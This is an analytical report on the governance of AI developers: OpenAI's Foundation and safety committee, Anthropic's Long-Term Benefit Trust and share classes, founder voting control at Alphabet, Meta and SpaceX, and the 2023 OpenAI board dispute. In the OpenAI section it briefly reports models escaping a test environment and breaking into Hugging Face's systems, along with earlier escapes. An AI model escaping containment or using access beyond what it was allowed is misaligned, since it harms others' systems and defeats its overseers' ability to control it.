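The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can observe all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The California Attorney General also secured an "effective approval right" for the committee over the company's actions on safety and security.

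It is unclear whether that right would let the committee stop staff from using a partly tested model inside the company. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", which suggests that it could, but the only order the agreement specifies is one to halt a release. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company and in a board resolution of September 2024, neither of which OpenAI has published.

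Documents like these can establish who has the authority to stop a release, but they can't show who uses it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman called nonprofit control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The testimony counts against Weissman's claim, but it reveals less about what would happen if the company's managers resisted, since by Kolter's account they never have.

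The committee's role in the Hugging Face incident is even less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

Its members are part-time directors, so they depend on others to tell them what is happening. The agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and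 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a strange description of a nonprofit that can veto safety decisions, although he was answering a question about who employs safety researchers.

### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Foundation's Class N rights or the move of either headquarters out of the state. An incomplete notice does not count. California's attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

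The agreement gives Bonta three weeks' notice of a proposal but no power to veto it. If he disliked the proposal, he could use that time to try to persuade OpenAI to drop it or to prepare to go to court. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement sets no fines or other penalties. Ending the agreement requires both sides' written consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own.

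The attorneys general also keep their general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. To intervene, they would first have to learn of such conduct. California's agreement entitles Bonta's office to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, but he relied on information from OpenAI when he approved the restructuring. His office has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement.

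### Nine directors on both boards

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. The Foundation said that he takes seriously the possibility of catastrophic risks from AI, and that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He also advises the US government's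 centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

The Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. It appointed a newcomer instead, so the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine.

Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's requirement for two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's text calls for one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed, Christiano does not qualify. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but criticized OpenAI for meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the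 intent".

OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. The concern is reasonable, because a separate board might know too little about the business to challenge its managers, or might learn of a problem too late. On safety, a shared director has much the same duty on both boards, since the company's board must put the mission first there too. The duties differ on commercial questions, and when directors must decide whether a question is commercial.

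Sharing directors with the company makes the Foundation's main power hard to use. The Foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors, but nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board and would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that if shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". To address this, the agreements provide for annual training on the directors' two sets of duties, given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

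### OpenAI's case and the critics' assessment

OpenAI argues more broadly that its mission needs money, and that the new structure lets it raise capital and attract staff while giving the Foundation a large share of the proceeds. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the change had opened the way to "significant resources" for the Foundation's work. The Foundation announced that month that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Jennings also argued that the conditions would let OpenAI remain an innovator while strengthening the safeguards on its technology.

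Critics reply that the money gives the Foundation the wrong incentives. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed when it decides whether to release a model. But the Foundation's directors would not personally receive the gains, so the incentive is probably weaker for them than for an employee with shares.

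In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, the same group checked 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, where the group saw no sign of a breach but had little means of checking. Two were not yet due: the second nonprofit-only director and the first annual public report on the mission. The group rated one commitment uncertain and another, on protecting teenagers and other users, partly met.

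The remaining three were "potentially noncompliant". They concerned putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board passes a narrow test of independence. But Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and the agreement lets the company's board decide whether such ties matter.

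Campaigners who opposed the restructuring made these judgements, but they did not claim to have proved any breach. The eight presumptions may be the most informative result, because even lawyers who had followed OpenAI for more than a year could not tell whether it was keeping those promises.

### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out listing that year, saying the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets after investors showed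 less interest than it had hoped.

Nothing in California's agreement ends the Foundation's control when the shares start trading. The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, and the company would generally need the Foundation's approval to sell shares with a vote on directors to the public. The committee's approval right is less certain to survive unchanged, because it depends on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it will. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has asked the US securities regulator to make sure that OpenAI discloses its governance risks before it lists, and wants the regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI has done so.

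## What Anthropic's charter and prospectus say

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The prospectus it had to publish to sell them says that buyers will have almost no influence over the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that two bodies choose all the directors: a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the business.

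### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The law on public benefit corporations does not make directors answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for the trust, which the company announced in 2023. The trust was set up to let people who own no shares in Anthropic choose most of the company's directors.

The trust does this through a special class of stock, Class T. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board now has seven seats. The trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

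The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four trustees. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

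Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

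Popular AI notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, gives two examples from the September 2026 charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object but no veto. A *Wall Street Journal* report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions, though the trust can probably do so only through the directors it elects.

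If the trustees wanted Anthropic's staff to stop using a half-tested model, the process might take longer than the tests. The trustees would first have to learn about the model, and neither example in loops covers a model that stays inside the company. They would then have to persuade or replace the four directors they had elected, and those four would have to outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive.

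### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table draws on the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October, Lichtenberg's account of that filing, and Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, employees, founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes | Does not convert |
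| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No | Unclear |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
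| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No | No expiry date |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Class A stock as a whole carries 49.9 per cent of that vote, so an investor who bought a tenth of it would have 4.99 per cent. Even if every other Class A holder sided with this investor, the founders would win with 50.1 per cent. Anthropic can issue more Class A stock without diluting the founders' share of the vote.

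Outside investors had slightly more power before the listing. According to loops, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock, which start-ups typically sell to investors, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' votes now decide all three seats. Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of the company but have no general vote.

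The founders never owned much of Anthropic by the standards of technology companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Dario Amodei had only about 2 per cent, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, so the seven founders together own roughly 9 per cent. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company and, as long as the Class F share exists, 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

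### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders can use that majority only if most of them agree on how to cast the Class F vote. Otherwise, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F vote does too, and the proposal passes with 60 per cent. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide the matter, although the founders' own Class A shares also count.

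As founders leave, it takes fewer people to control the Class F vote. Four make a majority when all seven founders are in Founder LLC, but if only three remain, two make a majority and could choose three of Anthropic's seven directors.

After 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, the Class F share disappears and Class A holders take over the general vote. They still could not quickly replace the directors, because the board then divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards because such boards make directors less responsive to shareholders, but they also slow hostile takeovers. The trust would keep its four seats, so new shareholders could not win a majority of the board however long they waited.

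### Four seats in law, three in practice

The trust's right to elect a majority of the board gives it less power if it leaves a seat empty. In early October 2026 the trust had three directors on the board: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. (loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell.) The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in mid-April, so the trust's directors can have held a majority for at most about seven weeks before Kreps left.

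With six directors, the board could split evenly between the trust's three and the other three. The September charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have overruled all the trust's directors with the support of his sister and Razavi. There is no evidence that the board ever split this way. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat, as loops urged it to do.

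Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, which involves the nominating committee and the employees. This gives insiders some influence over whether the trust has three directors or four.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic who is its president and chairs its board, sits on the nominating committee, which has a check on the trust. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has so much power over the board.

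### How the trust can be overruled

Anthropic said early on that "failsafe" provisions would let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85 per cent of the voting power.

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before the listing, contained no such override. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

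The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This is consistent with Popular AI's description of Class E stock, which lets employees vote on certain protections. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties would have to agree. It is less clear how large a majority each group would need, or whether the founders and employees could abolish the trust or only reverse some of its decisions.

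Even if the old 85 per cent threshold still applied, it would work differently now. If it counted general votes, no group of investors could reach it without the founders, because all the Class A stock carries only 49.9 per cent of those votes. To reach it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A vote.

If founders and employees held the power to override the trust, an activist investor could no longer buy enough shares to overrule the trustees and install managers who cared only about profit. But employees who own shares are among the "superstakeholders" whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift blamed for the pressure towards profit at AI companies. If the trust's directors delayed a lucrative model for a year, many of the people able to overrule the trust would stand to lose money. That group might also include many who joined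 Anthropic because of its mission.

The trust could also lose its stock to someone who does not share the mission. According to KSL, the filing would still require the directors in that case to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. The provisions leave the directors wide discretion, so they would be a weak substitute for a trust that could dismiss directors.

The trust agreement and a voting agreement were still unpublished in early October 2026. The trust agreement governs the trustees and may limit whom they can appoint as their successors. The trust also appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which loops warned could oblige it to choose directors in a particular way, making its control of four seats partly nominal. Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement. Without these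 terms, the charter shows that the trust can elect four directors but not how freely it chooses them.

### Whether the trust is too weak

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024). He argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. A month later he obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that the charter's only moderately important new information was the size of the votes needed to change the trust. He was slightly reassured to find nothing worse, but his concerns remained.

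The listing addresses part of this criticism. One worry in 2024 was that Amazon and Google owned enough stock to help overrule the trustees, but both now hold shares without general voting rights. Some check on the trustees also seems reasonable, since they would otherwise answer to nobody. His other complaint, that Anthropic had not published the details, still applied more than two years later.

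Other critics doubt that the trustees would use their power to make AI safer. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in place at the listing cover the last three fields well, but none is best known for work on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's newest director, Paul Christiano, is best known for such work. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly complains that at least one of the trust's appointees to Anthropic's board has shown no visible interest in existential risk.

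However, a trustee's main task is to judge directors, and a former central banker may be better at that than a machine learning researcher. In a statement Anthropic published when he joined, Bernanke said that how AI's potential plays out will depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". A trustee's lack of technical expertise matters more if the directors lack it too. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

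### Whether investors are too exposed

Investors could make the opposite complaint, that they put up the money but cannot protect it. The prospectus warns them that their votes will rarely change a result. Vonk writes that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, leaving seven founders and five trustees in charge of a system that millions of people rely on, with only governments to oversee them.

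Fried and Reiter had expected investors to be able to protect themselves from disaster by removing Anthropic's guardians. If the founders and employees now hold that power, outside investors have to hope that these insiders will use it on their behalf. They might, because each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the founders would lose that wealth if the trust ruined the company. But this incentive would weaken as the founders gave their shares away.

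Anthropic says it limited investors' power to protect its mission. According to KSL, the filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In a letter to investors, the founders reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even if Anthropic loses ground to competitors. They cite a model they initially withheld from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, however, thought the filing as a whole played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

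Buyers were at least warned, and unequal voting rights are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. He also cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980 such technology companies had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control. The figures are also weak evidence about the trust, since ordinary multi-class shares give extra power to founders, who, unlike the trustees, gain when the share price rises.

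### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's clearest influence has been on who sits on the board. The directors it has chosen include two current or former heads of large companies, Narasimhan and Hastings, and Hastings is now the lead independent director. The trust has also chosen new members of its own, most recently Stubbs, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. These choices affect every later board decision, but it is hard to tell how a different board would have acted.

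The trust also has a less visible role in Anthropic's safety framework. The company has consulted it on changes to the framework, which the board then approves, and has given it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. The trustees can then raise objections, and managers have a reason to listen because the trustees have power over four directors. The public may never learn of the trust's most effective interventions.

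One decision suggests that this influence is limited. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped one of its most important promises, which was to pause work on a dangerous model whether or not a competitor had released one as good. If the company followed its usual procedure, it consulted the trustees first. Either they shared the managers' judgement, perhaps because they thought that pausing alone would achieve little, or they objected and Anthropic went ahead anyway.

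## Control at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

AGI research is one activity among many at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. None of them has a body like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation to protect a mission, so shareholders control the board through their votes. At three of the four, one or two founders hold most of those votes.

### Who holds the votes

Alphabet's founders control the company through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page has 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3 per cent. Together they can outvote all the other shareholders, but neither can alone. If they disagreed about who should sit on the board, the other shareholders would decide. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes, so these awards never dilute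 the founders' control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, can win a majority shareholder vote without anyone else's support. He had 60.8 per cent of the votes at the company's May 2026 meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

Elon Musk has the largest voting majority. SpaceX absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares that June. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk had 85.1 per cent of the votes before the listing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would have about 82.3 per cent afterwards if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. Holders of Class B shares elect a majority of SpaceX's directors by themselves, so Musk would keep control of the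 board even if he lost his overall majority, as long as he held most of the Class B votes.

Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI and also builds its own models, has no controlling shareholder. Each share carries one vote, and ownership is widely dispersed. Holders of 7.43 billion shares could vote at its December 2025 meeting, and about 5.18 billion shares counted in the vote on a new stock plan (Microsoft, 2025). At that turnout, investors with about 35 per cent of the company could outvote the rest. Thousands of funds and individuals would have to organise to reach that figure, and each would spend time and money for a tiny share of the benefit. Effective control therefore rests mostly with Microsoft's directors and executives, unless they do something bad enough to unite the shareholders against them.

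### What outside shareholders asked for

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports that the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time in 2026. Their average support was 7.6 per cent, down from 21.4 per cent in 2024.

These figures include the founders' votes. Alphabet and Meta don't publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how everyone else voted. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged Meta's shareholders to demand a breakdown, but that proposal failed too.

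Outside support is fairly easy to estimate at Meta. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*. No shareholder proposal in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) received more than 1.35 billion votes in favour, so he cannot have cast his votes for any of them. Subtracting his votes from the total against a proposal leaves the outside votes against it. The proposal about AI data, for example, received 504 million votes in favour and 4,447 million against. About 1,028 million of the votes against came from other shareholders, so outside support was 33 per cent.

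The table applies the same method to Alphabet, assuming that Page and Brin voted as the board recommended. The Alphabet counts come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

| Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support among all votes | Support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12% | 31% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9% | 24% |
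| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 461 | 11,863 | 4% | 10% |
| Alphabet: report on AI and water use | 185 | 12,131 | 2% | 4% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data | 504 | 4,447 | 10% | 33% |
| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 328 | 4,629 | 7% | 21% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31% | 79% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 1,313 | 3,648 | 26% | 85% |

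None of the AI proposals would have passed without the founders' votes. By the same estimate, the founders' votes did defeat proposals for equal voting at both companies and, at Meta, proposals to hold a yearly vote on executive pay and to publish voting results by share class. Even if those proposals had passed, they would only have advised the board to act.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts outside support for equal voting at 96 per cent, based on excluding all Class B shares, including those that neither founder owns. The choice of which shares to exclude matters more for executive pay. Most outside votes opposed Alphabet's pay programme if all Class B shares are excluded, but about 52 per cent supported it if only the founders' votes are excluded.

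Microsoft's shareholders voted on six outside proposals in December 2025, three of them about AI, according to Boardroom Alpha (2025). The AI proposals concerned data use, training-data ethics and tools for the oil and gas industry. All six failed. GeekWire reported that the two most successful, both about human rights, each won more than a quarter of the votes after protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. A human rights proposal at Meta won 4 per cent, or about 14 per cent without Zuckerberg's votes. The proposals differed, but the gap suggests that outside investors also respond to recent controversy. Microsoft's next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026.

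None of these proposals addressed who could stop a dangerous model, or whether staff may use one before its tests are finished. The closest was the request to add AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. Its supporters argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that this would assure shareholders that the board was overseeing the risks. Alphabet replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025.

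In mid-2025 Alphabet agreed to set up a board committee on risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles. The committee met once that year. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as the only concession won by a shareholder proposal, but the lawsuit is a more likely cause.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to limit their future owner's power before they sold the company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders secured an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology.

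Google never published a list of the ethics board's members. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters with Musk present, according to a later New York Times account. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google.

In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed a confidential Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, this power was arguably greater than any the OpenAI Foundation has now. But neither company published the agreement, so outsiders could not tell who would decide that a system counted as AGI or how the board would enforce its rights.

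DeepMind's founders also wanted legal separation. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years seeking a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. In one version of the plan, DeepMind would have become a company without shareholders, and Alphabet would have kept funding its research. The New York Times reported that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Google ended the talks in 2021.

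Google had an obvious reason to refuse DeepMind independence, because it was funding the company. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived a debt of about £1.1 billion that year. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to explain to shareholders why they had given up control of such an expensive asset. But Page and Brin had enough votes to protect the directors if they had wanted DeepMind to be independent, so the refusal probably reflects their own preferences as well as the law.

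In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The new unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models that much of Alphabet's business depends on. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

In 2025, Google DeepMind said that Legg leads its AGI Safety Council, which considers extreme risks from very capable systems. The council works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. Under the company's safety framework, one or more of these councils, or a Google-wide compliance council, reviews the plan for dealing with any model that approaches a dangerous level of capability.

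The councils probably know far more about the models than an outside ethics board would. They could also act much faster than Anthropic's trustees to tell staff to stop using a half-tested model. But they have no known legal protection from the managers whose projects they review. If the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, overruled them, they could appeal only to a board that Page and Brin can replace.

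### xAI's change of legal form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months before May 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

xAI then merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation. Its directors have no special duty to weigh the public's interests when they make decisions about Grok.

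The change may have made little practical difference, since Musk controlled xAI either way and the public could not have sued to enforce the company's stated purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission. A benefit corporation that doesn't need outside approval can drop its public purpose whenever enough of its shareholders agree.

### How a research unit disappears from the accounts

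Investors may learn very little about a listed company's work on AGI from its audited accounts. American companies must report results separately for their main operating segments, which are broadly the parts of the business that can earn revenue and whose results top managers review when allocating money. A research laboratory that serves the whole group may not qualify as a segment.

Alphabet reported three segments in 2025, Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. It moved DeepMind out of Other Bets, a collection of newer businesses, in 2023. It now reports the cost of developing general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which also include items such as legal costs and philanthropy. That category lost $16.76 billion in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this Alphabet spent on Gemini, or how Google DeepMind divided its budget between capabilities and safety.

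Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development that year. An extra $1 billion training run would have raised the total by less than 2 per cent, so even a careful reader of the accounts could miss it. DeepMind's British company files its own accounts, but its revenue has come from other parts of Alphabet. It reported a profit of £44 million in 2020 after years of losses, largely because Alphabet paid it more.

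SpaceX's AI segment accounts for roughly a third of the company's revenue and six-sevenths of its capital spending, based on figures from The Primer Desk. The segment combines Grok with X and computing infrastructure, so outsiders can't calculate what xAI's models cost or earn.

Even perfect financial reporting would omit most safety decisions. If Google DeepMind delayed a model for three months, or its staff used one internally before testing was complete, Alphabet would not have to disclose it in its accounts unless the consequences mattered to investors. The safety frameworks and system cards that companies write fill some of this gap, but they are about models and rarely cover who argued for a delay and who overruled those people.

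### Whether ordinary listed companies are more accountable

There is a good case for preferring an ordinary listed company to the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its rules are familiar, and courts have long applied them. It must publish its directors' shareholdings and its vote counts, while important contracts behind the OpenAI and Anthropic structures remain unpublished. Its directors have one main goal, so they can't excuse a bad commercial decision by appealing to humanity's interests. Shareholders can also sue over neglected duties without the minimum holding that Delaware requires for suits over a PBC's balancing duty. The settlement that produced Alphabet's risk committee is evidence that shareholder suits can work even when founders control the votes.

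A large group may also have enough money to be cautious. Alphabet earned $132 billion in 2025, mostly from products other than AI models, and could delay a model without running out of money. Musk makes a related argument for founder control. He told the Economist in July, in remarks quoted by Webull, that he needed it to focus on the next five to ten years instead of quarterly results.

These advantages mainly protect investors, because the wider public has no independent claim on an ordinary company's decisions. Pay also ties executives to investors' interests. Alphabet's performance shares pay out according to how its shareholder return compares with that of other large companies. Meta's directors took the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs into account when setting 2025 bonuses, according to Meta (2026). Progress on "societal issues" was also one of Meta's four priorities that year,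 but none had a fixed weight.

Some shareholder rights are also getting weaker. RTÉ reported that SpaceX's rules force some disputes with investors into private arbitration, which could prevent a public lawsuit like the one at Alphabet. For the 2026 season, the US securities regulator stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Founder control is spreading too. Lichtenberg reports that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

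A company can be listed and also have a mission guardian, and Anthropic designed its share listing to leave its trust in place. Listing gives the public better information about money and votes, and a guardian can give someone other than investors a say over safety. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed but have no mission guardian, and their founders can ignore most of what outside shareholders do with the information. Microsoft's shareholders have more power in principle, but they have not yet used it to change who makes decisions about its AI.

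## What happened when control was contested in boardrooms and courts

OpenAI's directors, unlike Microsoft's shareholders, have used their strongest power. They fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and within five days most of them had agreed to give up their seats.

### Five days at OpenAI

The nonprofit's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Fried and Reiter, who reconstruct the dispute mostly from press reports, find almost no legal limits on the directors' power. The board fully controlled the for-profit company, and its members apparently owed no duty except to pursue the mission. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of that company but had no seat on the board.

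At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that the board was dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call and resigned in protest when he heard. The board announced that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman not consistently candid, which hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had a few minutes' warning, but said publicly that it remained committed to the partnership.

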